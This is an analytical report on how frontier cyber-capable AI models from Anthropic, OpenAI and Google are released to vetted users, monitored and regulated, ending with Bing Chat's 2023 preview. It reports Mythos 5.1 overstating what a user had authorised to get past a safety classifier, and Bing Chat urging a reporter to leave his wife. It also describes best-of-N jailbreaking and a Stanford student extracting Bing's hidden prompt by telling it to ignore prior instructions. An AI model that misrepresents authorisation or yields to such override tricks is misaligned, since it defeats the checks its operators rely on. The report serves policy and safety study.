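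In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found little precedent for using these powers on a hosted model. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, apart from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for extending that worry to every foreigner.

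Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users receive only answers to their questions and never see the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes treating this as a release of the technology as "a considerable stretch".

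The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting a very large number of its answers and training another model on them. *Harvard Law Review* doubted that this argument would succeed. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished computer program is not an export, even though a skilled person can slowly work out its source code. By the same reasoning, ordinary use of a model should not count as an export just because distillation is possible.

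Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, but that did not settle whether the department could impose another. Until that is settled, a developer that receives an informal request has to consider what might happen if it refuses.

### The unpublished framework

The White House presented the review framework to companies on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, according to Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. Google had already said in July that it gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

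Because the White House did not publish the framework, most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) from 4 August, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights are kept private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day government review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only certain employees can use it, and detailed logs are kept of everyone who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

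Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes the tests more relevant to what customers will receive, since a model's abilities and safeguards can change late in development. It also means that testers would find any serious problem when a delay would hurt the developer most.

A month later, on 9 September, Axios's second *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or how to define a covered model. Companies had commented on a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting, so they were relying largely on memory. The final version had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that month that the framework was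 still unpublished.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no formal enforcement mechanism. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. None of these commitments concerns who gets a model first, so the accord did not replace the June order's provisions on trusted partners. On 3 December officials and the companies were still setting deadlines for carrying out the accord, the latest at the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

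### The case for a government role

A developer can measure how well its model finds software flaws but may not know which flaws a foreign intelligence service is looking for or which public systems are badly defended. The NSA may know both, which is a good reason to let it design some of the tests and advise on which organisations need protection first. The benefit depends on officials sharing enough for developers to act on. Anthropic said the June letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence by the time it suspended the models.

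Outside review can also counter commercial pressure. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks before the directive. Its latest valuation was above $900 billion, and it was competing with OpenAI for many of the same customers. A developer that waits for more testing may lose business to one that does not. A rule for all developers would remove that disadvantage, but a voluntary framework only reduces it, because any company can decline to join. Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

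The government may also reach organisations that developers overlook. In the June order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Few of these organisations would rank high on a developer's list of critical software makers. If officials used their influence over early access to include them, they could correct some of the developers' bias towards large companies.

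### Secrecy and favouritism

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to regulating such important technology through "secret, voluntary rules", Forlini reported. Keeping the cyber tests classified is sound, because a published test could show attackers what the government worries about or let developers train their models to pass. Those reasons do not apply to the application procedure, the criteria for trusted partners or a way to appeal. Without these, a rejected company cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked contacts in Washington.

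*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that mainly large companies had previewed the rules, while open-source developers were largely absent. The framework does not restrict models with public weights, so it places no direct burden on those developers. They could still lose out if larger competitors get months of practice with the reviewers, or if only well-connected companies qualify as trusted partners.

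Political favour is another concern. A source told Axios, for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Anthropic had little of that goodwill in June. The Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk in March, after the two sides failed to agree on limits to military use of its models. Anthropic received a binding directive, while OpenAI received only a request two weeks later. This may be because Fable 5 was already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the Commerce Department, but that is hard to rule out because the decision was made in secret.

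### Allies and other governments

The June directive treated citizens of close allies the same as citizens of rival states. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet Britons lost access along with everyone else. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) said the decision would "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific. Governments and companies there had learned that they could suddenly lose a model they relied on because of a decision in Washington.

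The framework did little to reassure US allies. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that allies didn't know how the administration would apply the framework because its text was private.

By July, India had also gone from lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos to negotiating with American officials. Export restrictions were still reported as the main obstacle, although Lutnick had already withdrawn the licence requirement. These restrictions may have been the continuing coordination between Anthropic and the government over foreign partners.

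## What each level of access allows, and how access escapes the chosen group

After choosing its first users, a developer has to decide what each of them may do with the model. Anthropic increasingly does this by changing the filters around a model, so the same weights can serve the public, a hospital's security team and a firm that tests power grids. OpenAI and Google have also built separate cyber models for vetted users. All three companies use contracts and login rules to limit access to the people they approved, but these controls can fail.

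### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Like the first Fable and Mythos models in June, they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but users have to apply for Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the same price for both.

A safeguard classifier checks each request to Fable for high-risk work. In cybersecurity, that includes penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). If the classifier blocks such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In biology, where the classifier catches most research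 tasks, Opus 5 takes over. A vetted Mythos user can get an answer to the same request from the new model.

Approval covers one field at a time. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens only the cyber safeguards, so a security engineer using Mythos is still subject to the biology filter. Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

In April, members of Project Glasswing had a model that nobody else could use. By November, anyone could buy the same model vetted users had for ordinary programming, and vetted users' only advantage was being able to use it in fields blocked for the public. The public waits less under this arrangement, but the safety of the public version depends heavily on the classifier. If the classifier misses a dangerous request, the user gets an answer from the same model that vetted users have.

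Rerouting also affects users with harmless requests. After Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought it had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking group found that the model was unchanged but the classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 later scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards intervened in tasks unrelated to security. The older model can also be more vulnerable to attack. In Anthropic's own attack tests of version 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model (paddo, 2026).

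Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a smaller gap between the new versions of Fable and Mythos, which scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a related test of scientific work. The tests differ, so the smaller gap does not show how much the safeguards improved between versions.

### What a fall in blocked requests means

In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

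These figures count every block, whether it interrupted a student's homework or a real attack, so they don't show how many were justified. If Anthropic is right that the safeguards are equally robust, most of the blocks it removed were probably needless, but the figures still don't show how many of the remaining blocks fall on legitimate work.

The count also comes from only three of Anthropic's applications: its chat website, the programming tool Claude Code, and an assistant called Cowork. Companies that build their own software on the model may see a different change.

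It is also hard to tell from a percentage fall how often people are interrupted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the original Fable's filter interrupted under 5% of sessions on average. That figure cannot be combined with the later ones, because one long session can contain several blocks. The average also hides large differences between users, since a novelist may never trigger the filter while a security engineer may trigger it every day.

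A developer can also block fewer harmless requests by changing its rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported a 60% drop in harmless cybersecurity requests flagged by mistake. The number fell partly because Anthropic had decided to let Fable search for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. That decision would have reduced the number even if the classifier had become no better at recognising danger.

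Anthropic made a similar change to Fable 5's biology filter. The company rewrote the document that defines allowed and forbidden content, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. Such a change benefits biologists, but it involves both a technical improvement and a judgment about acceptable risk.

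### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its earlier Cyber Verification Program, which had loosened safeguards only on its Opus and Sonnet models, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

The login rules below distinguish between accounts, which people log in to, and API keys, which programs often use to reach a model. An API key is a string of characters that works for anyone who has it.

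| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Login rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Organisations and individuals who do security work | No default limit for organisations; one person for an individual | Multi-factor login and keys replaced weekly; from 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant login and no long-lived keys |
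| Red Team Access | Also penetration testing, simulated attacks and exploit development, with permission | Testing firms, in-house red teams and government red teams | Up to 75 | Phishing-resistant login; API keys turned off in Anthropic's developer console |
| Specialized Access | Also authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations that need to do such tests | Up to 25 | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices |

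People outside the programme can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts. But Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on those models block most cyber work.

Even the highest tier prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage and attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. In the Red Team tier, filters also block attempts to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). An electricity company does not qualify for Specialized Access just because it runs critical infrastructure, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most such companies.

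Anthropic's product page describes Mythos 5.2 as a model for vetted organisations, but the programme's rules also give it to individuals with Defense Access. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid plan can therefore use a model from a family that only about 50 organisations had access to in April. A user's access tier is now a better guide to what they can do than the name of the model they use.

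Anthropic tested the filters with CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges under each setting. Without membership, the safeguards blocked each of the 50 attempts at its first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

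ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) pointed out that that last result, 68%, is effectively the same as the model's 67.6% without safeguards. On this test, moving from Defense to Red Team Access therefore removes essentially all of the safeguards' effect. Specialized Access also permits work on more dangerous targets, which the benchmark may not include.

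The test is small, since five attempts at the same challenge provide less information than attempts at five different ones. It also measures only attacks, so it cannot show whether Defense Access lets a malware analyst work without interruption. Anthropic warns that members may still find permitted work blocked. The results are for Opus 5.5, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on the same benchmark, so a Red Team member using Mythos can probably do more than these results suggest.

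### From malware analysis to a client's network

Suppose a security firm wants to use Mythos to analyse malware and later to test its clients' networks. It would need several separate approvals.

The firm first applies for Defense Access. An owner or administrator submits a single application with the firm's legal name, address and registration number, verifies their identity, describes the work and attests to the login controls. The firm should apply from a developer console or Enterprise account, because Anthropic does not offer the higher tiers on its smaller Team plan. After approval, staff can study malware found on the firm's own machines. Studying a client's malware needs further permission, because Anthropic treats work for customers as "external use" at every tier.

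Penetration testing requires Red Team Access. To get it, the firm must attest to stricter controls, such as background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic, and prove its competence with something like a testing accreditation. It can keep using Defense Access while it waits for approval. Once approved, the team named in the application can attack the firm's own network, but still not a client's.

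To serve clients, the firm registers what Anthropic calls a managed service. It explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It also names a security contact and the company officer who signs off. The October edition of Anthropic's rules required applicants to confirm six security commitments as well. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The firm's staff may then run the model against a client's systems and hand over a report that they have reviewed. The client may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

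The rules limit members to systems they have permission to test, so the firm also needs the client's permission. Unlike in-house and government red teams, commercial testing firms do not have to confirm in their application that each test is authorised, even though they attack other people's systems. Anthropic largely has to trust them to follow the rules.

The model itself offers only limited protection against users who falsely claim permission. In Anthropic's safety tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. In rare cases, to get around a safety classifier or a faulty permission check, Mythos 5.1 overstated what a user had authorised.

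If the client is a power company that wants its grid controls tested, the firm must apply for Specialized Access. It has to list the tasks it cannot do with Red Team Access and show that it is authorised to test such systems. These reviews have no target date, so the firm would be unwise to promise the client a start date.

### How OpenAI's and Google's rules compare

Alongside Daybreak's Blue and Red tiers, OpenAI governs what companies may do through a contract, the participant terms attached to their application form. These terms cover much the same work as Anthropic's lower two tiers. They permit malware analysis, vulnerability research, planning for red-team exercises and authorised security tests. They forbid unauthorised attacks on live systems, theft of login details, and help for organisations under sanctions.

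A company may give access only to its own staff who have a valid need for it. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised use, which includes its own employees using the model for a purpose that OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and the usual limits on a customer's financial liability do not apply. These penalties give companies a strong reason to supervise their staff, but they might also make employees reluctant to report mistakes.

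OpenAI has stricter terms for its government version. Contractors and security vendors may use it only to support approved government work. They may not build it into a product, resell it or use it to protect their own corporate networks. A contractor that defends a ministry's network would therefore need other access to run the same checks on its own network.

Google DeepMind permits dual-use work only for defence and academic research. It allows authorised attack simulations, malware analysis and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). Every user needs an individual login, and their organisation must track which employees use the model and how.

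Google limits the model to security staff, so most of the programmers who write the code cannot use it. A programmer repairing a flaw may need to ask a security colleague to run the model. Anthropic, by contrast, recommends Defense Access for developers whose work touches on security, which exposes the model to more people but puts it closer to those who make the repairs. As a partial substitute, Google's other cloud customers can use its code-repair tool, CodeMender, with publicly available models, according to Flynn.

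The companies also differ on passing access to outsiders. Google bans partners from sharing, redistributing or selling it, OpenAI requires partners to get its written consent, and Anthropic reviews each service separately. A flat ban is the easiest rule to enforce, but it makes small organisations that outsource their security harder to reach.

### Shared logins and the Sora leak

An API key doesn't show who is using it. An employee can paste one into a shared document, or a thief can copy it from a badly protected server. If the company replaces its keys every week, a stolen key stops working within seven days, but a thief can use those days to search a large program for flaws.

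This is why Anthropic is moving members to a system called Workload Identity Federation. A program proves its identity through an account it already has, such as one with a cloud provider, and receives a temporary credential with limited permissions. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* explains that this leaves no permanent Anthropic key to leak. A thief who takes over the cloud account could presumably still get in.

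Login rules do little to stop an approved user who wants to share access. In November 2024, several artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put up a page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, where anyone could make videos using the artists' access. They complained in an open letter that OpenAI was using artists for unpaid testing and publicity, and that they needed its approval to share their videos. OpenAI responded that participation was voluntary. After about three hours, it paused early access for all the artists, including those not involved in the leak.

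Because the artists had real identities and legitimate access, a passport check or a better login system would not have stopped them. They acted out of a grievance, so fairer treatment might have. How a developer treats its pilot users can therefore affect security as well as goodwill.

OpenAI could end the outsiders' access because it hosted Sora itself. Three hours of public access to the video generator did limited harm, but three hours with a strong cyber model could do more, because a developer cannot take back a working exploit that someone has saved. The artists' case is only a rough guide to cyber programmes, whose members have signed stricter terms and often depend on the model to protect their own systems.

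Some of Anthropic's rules would limit a similar leak. In the Red Team and Specialized tiers, a company can add only people on the team named in its application. If it exceeds its user limit in the developer console, all its workspaces lose programme access until it removes enough users.

Defense Access is looser. On a Team plan, it applies to every user in the organisation, and the administrator cannot exclude anyone. A small company may therefore give its accountant the same cyber abilities as its security engineer. Each extra account is another that a criminal could take over, even if the accountant has no interest in misusing those abilities.

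### Contractors and customers

Many companies hire outsiders to do their security work, so the people who need the model often don't work for the organisation that passed the checks. Anthropic tells companies that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. This makes the firm directly answerable to Anthropic, but a client may have to wait for its usual tester to be approved or switch to an approved one. Anthropic also considers the risk that an applicant will divert a model's capabilities to someone else, which matters for contractors because they may serve many clients.

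A security vendor can extend access much further by building a restricted model into something it sells. Anthropic distinguishes between three arrangements according to how much control the customer gets:

- In a managed service, the vendor's staff operate the model and the customer receives only finished work.
- In a constrained product, the customer uses a tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output.
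- In an unconstrained product, the customer may be able to give the model its own instructions.

In early October, Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. It has since opened applications for constrained products at the Defense level, as long as the vendor lets Anthropic keep the data. It doesn't yet accept unconstrained products, which would let a customer use the model much as an approved member does without passing the same checks. A vendor that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

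Two vendors that joined the programme described different uses for their access. Cycode, which sells software for securing code, announced before the October rules that its verified access strengthened its platform "across the board", including tools that check whether a flaw is exploitable and write repairs. Cycode clearly meant its customers to benefit from its access, though this does not mean they could direct the restricted model. Reclaim Security said that the model would inform its research but never run a repair in a customer's systems. Reclaim's approach passes on less of the model's ability and would be easier for Anthropic to supervise.

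Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner for Enterprise customers, now runs on Mythos 5.2, and customers can use it without joining the Cyber Verification Program. A list of flaws is useful to attackers too, so the scanner also raises the problem of establishing who owns the code.

Members can also pass on what they learn without passing on the model. Anthropic at first restricted this, but changed its position in May to let Mythos users tell others about threats that might affect them (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). The restriction would have left some organisations exposed to flaws that a Glasswing partner had already found. A warning can help an attacker who sees it before a fix is ready, but a warning about one flaw gives away far less than access to a model that can find thousands.

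### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets someone copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, without stealing a login or the weights. Anthropic says illicit distillation happens at industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. The company that trained the copy decides who can use it, and Anthropic cannot revoke that access.

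The Fable/Mythos split offers some protection against copying. Fable sends blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so anyone who trains a copy on those answers is learning from the older model. But Fable answers other requests with the same model that powers Mythos, and skill at ordinary programming also helps with finding and exploiting security flaws. Restricting Mythos to a small group therefore cannot fully protect its abilities from being copied while the public can buy Fable.

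Fable's classifiers have screened for attempted distillation since the first version in June, according to The Decoder. Anthropic describes the protections in Fable 5.2 as its strongest so far. It has also extended to all of the model's API customers a feature that makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract. Anthropic previously reported that the techniques used in Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%.

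That range is wider than it looks, because a copier would keep ten times as much data at 90% as at 99%. The figure also measures only how much data is collected, not how good the resulting copies are. A copier who chooses well might still train a useful model on a tenth of the answers, so outsiders would need to test the copies to know how much protection the measures give.

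## How use is monitored, and what a small pilot can detect

A developer running a pilot wants to know whether anyone is misusing the model and how often it fails. Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring designed mainly to catch misuse. How well a pilot can estimate the failure rate also depends on how many organisations take part and how closely they resemble later users.

### From a prompt to a human reviewer

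Suppose an engineer at a bank asks Claude Mythos 5.2 to look for flaws in the bank's payment software. If the request passes the looser filter for vetted users, the model answers. By default, Anthropic requires the prompt and answer to be stored for 30 days.

Anthropic introduced this rule on 9 June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and has applied it to every Fable and Mythos model since. The rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention, since Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. If the bank uses the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the copy stays in that cloud. But a member of the Cyber Verification Program who uses Google's cloud must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

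Storing the data lets automated systems compare many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Spying and extortion campaigns can also look harmless when each request is viewed alone. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that a thief using a stolen key can look harmless in the same way.

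Help Net Security also noted that Anthropic has argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" but not for 30 days in particular. The limit makes slow attacks harder to detect. Someone who makes one suspicious request every six weeks would never have two in storage at once, unless the system had already flagged the first.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. When an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each time they do so. Members of the Cyber Verification Program normally have to accept this human review. In October, this requirement kept most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service out of the programme, because Bedrock did not yet support human review.

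Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It may keep a flagged session for up to two years, even if the customer has zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. So a false alarm could leave a bank's confidential code in storage long after the engineer has finished the work.

### Warnings, bans and fault reports

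Anthropic can warn users who break its rules, suspend them or end their access. It can also narrow or withdraw a verified member's extra permissions. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists warnings, suspensions and terminations but does not match them to particular violations, so members can't easily predict which penalty a mistake would bring.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed. These figures cover all its users, so they don't show how often it acts against vetted ones, but the reversals do indicate that some bans are mistaken. A mistaken ban would be especially harmful to a pilot user, who cannot get the same model by opening another account.

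OpenAI's terms for companies in its cyber programme hold the customer responsible for everything done with its approved logins. If OpenAI has concerns, it can demand more documents or add conditions instead of cutting the customer off. This lets it deal with a careless team that is doing useful work.

Users can also report faults. Anthropic has a form for approved security workers whose legitimate requests the filters still block. In a letter to one of them, published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic told the user to check first that the request came from the approved account and fell within the permitted work. The user could then submit the details, and Anthropic's staff would review the block.

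Anthropic probably learns more from this process about excessive blocking than about wrong answers. An engineer notices a blocked request immediately and has a reason to complain. If the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the engineer may spend a day on it without telling Anthropic, or may never notice the mistake. Filters designed to detect attacks would be unlikely to flag the exchange.

### Confidentiality against detection

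Many organisations that could make good use of a strong cyber model also hold confidential information, such as legal advice or unpublished financial results. Anthropic expected them to dislike the 30-day rule. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quoted a company report predicting that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

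Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customers' objections. They generally understood why Anthropic wanted to store data, but adding Anthropic to the companies that held their data meant notifying their own customers and changing contracts. Many also accepted that a person should check the alerts, as long as that person was one of their own employees, already trained and cleared to see the material.

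Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September as a compromise, after consulting more than 100 customers. The customer still keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, but in its own cloud storage and under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes, looking for attempts to develop cyber or biological attack capabilities and for signs of stolen logins. If it finds something, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversation and decides what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert, but cannot see the data behind it.

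According to Metz, Anthropic planned to start rolling out an early version of the system on 23 November. Members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero data retention could keep it for Mythos 5.2 until the system was available to them.

| Arrangement | Who stores prompts and answers | What automated systems can check | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for Mythos | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Single requests and patterns over time | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
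| Temporary exception with zero data retention | Nobody, unless a system flags the conversation or the law requires storage | Mainly single requests | Anthropic, if it has kept the conversation |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, for 30 days | Single requests and patterns over time | The customer's staff |

The temporary exception is the weakest of the three for detection. Anthropic's filters still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic keeps the results even when it doesn't keep the conversation. But by its own argument, it could miss an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic has vetted these customers, which lowers the risk that they will attack anyone, but their approved logins are valuable to a thief.

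Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should work well against stolen logins, because a bank that learns of a thief in its account wants to stop them. The bank's staff also know which security tests their managers have approved, which an outside reviewer would have to guess. The system is weaker if the customer is at fault. A manager who ordered an illegal attack might also control the team that receives the alert, and Anthropic would have to rely on the customer's explanation.

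Anthropic may also learn less from this system. It has acknowledged that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. If customers don't share their conclusions, Anthropic will know how many alerts its software produced but not how many were correct. Still, for a bank whose only other option is zero data retention, scanning stored data clearly improves detection.

Under zero data retention, OpenAI's existing safety systems judge each interaction on its own, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). In August, OpenAI began testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the text. At that stage, customers could store the data themselves or let OpenAI store it under keys the customers controlled, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention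 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI now requires customers who combine the system with zero data retention to provide the storage.

Google DeepMind requires Fairwind partners to track their own employees' use, so an employer can tell which engineer made a strange request and ask why. But if a criminal spreads an attack across stolen accounts at five companies, each company may see only a few ordinary-looking requests, so someone still has to compare the companies' records.

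### What a clean record can prove

If a pilot ends and nobody has found a serious failure, the developer still needs to know how high the true failure rate could be. If each session fails with probability p, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. At any higher failure rate, a pilot of the same size would show no failures less than 5% of the time.

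For a large n, that value is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean sessions, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A model that failed at that rate would fail 30,000 times in 100 million sessions. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the pilot can't show that.

A pilot of 10,000 sessions will usually miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a pilot of that size. A developer would need about 300,000 independent sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

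The calculation also assumes that users and monitoring systems together catch every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 0.06%, and if they catch one in ten, it rises to 0.3%. A failure can go uncounted when, for example, an engineer discards a wrong answer without reporting it. Better reporting can therefore improve a pilot as much as adding thousands of sessions.

Sessions in a real pilot are also not independent. Engineers at one company work on the same code, use the same tools and learn from the same colleagues. If a model handles their first hundred requests well, the next hundred provide less new information than a hundred requests from other companies would.

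Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-group correlation. It is 0 if two sessions from the same company are no more alike than two from different companies, and 1 if sessions from the same company always have the same result. If each company has m sessions and the correlation is ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of sessions divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 organisations, 200 sessions each and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or 10.95. The 10,000 sessions are therefore equivalent to only about 913 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.33%.

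| Pilot with no observed failures | Total sessions | Effective sample | 95% upper bound | Failures at that rate in 100 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 50 organisations, 200 sessions each | 10,000 | 913 | 0.33% | about 330,000 |
| 50 organisations, 2,000 sessions each | 100,000 | 991 | 0.30% | about 300,000 |
| 200 organisations, 50 sessions each | 10,000 | 2,899 | 0.10% | about 100,000 |

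Running the pilot ten times as long barely helps. With 50 organisations and a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample cannot exceed 1,000, however many sessions they run. Spreading the same 10,000 sessions over 200 organisations lowers the bound by about two thirds. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in June. This should have made it considerably more informative about ordinary failures, provided the new members did different work from the existing members.

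The value of 0.05 is an illustration. A developer can't measure how strongly failures cluster in a pilot that had none, so it would have to estimate the correlation from earlier models or from more common problems, such as wrongly blocked requests. The formula is also approximate for very rare events. Still, a developer who treats related sessions as independent will be too confident.

### Why good behaviour by vetted users says little about the public

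The rule of three applies only to the population the sessions came from. Ten thousand sessions without a failure at banks and software companies don't give an upper limit on the failure rate for students, small clinics or criminals.

This problem is most serious for misuse. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use a new model to attack someone if they could. That would be 10,000 people among 100 million users. A perfect vetting process would admit none of them to the pilot, and the developer would correctly count zero attacks. More sessions with the same kind of user would make that count more precise, but the developer still wouldn't learn how those 10,000 people would use the model.

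Attackers also look for failures deliberately. Suppose a safeguard fails on 0.03% of attempts, the upper bound after 10,000 clean sessions. An ordinary user who makes one risky request would almost never get past it. An attacker who tries 500 independent variations has about a 14% chance of at least one success, and one who tries 10,000 has about a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker may do better by learning from each refusal. One success can spread quickly because the attacker can publish the wording that worked.

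A pilot may not test the safeguards the public will face. Sessions with Mythos are little evidence of how well Fable's stricter filters resist attack. Anthropic had outside testers examine those filters before it released Fable 5, yet within days Amazon researchers described a way around some of them. Deliberate attacks by hired testers are better evidence than a count of sessions without incident, but they cover only the methods the testers think of.

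### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft moved from internal testing to a much more varied group of users when it previewed Bing Chat, a chatbot in its Bing search engine that ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. It opened the preview to people from a waiting list on 7 February 2023. Within the first week, it had testers in 169 countries, who were ordinary users and journalists rather than vetted specialists.

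Within about two days of the launch, a Stanford student got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and its internal name, Sydney, by telling it to ignore what it had been told before. Another user asked about showings of a new film, and the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and accused the user of behaving badly. An independent researcher checked Microsoft's launch demonstration and found that the chatbot had misreported figures from a clothing company's accounts. On 14 February, during a conversation that lasted about two hours, it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

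Microsoft's average ratings gave little sign of this. On 15 February the company reported that users had approved of 71% of the answers they rated. Such an average can stay high while a few conversations go badly wrong, so a developer also needs to read the worst ones.

In the same post, Microsoft said the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft admitted it had not fully expected people to use the chatbot for entertainment and general conversation. Its testers had been thinking about search, where a person usually asks a few questions and leaves.

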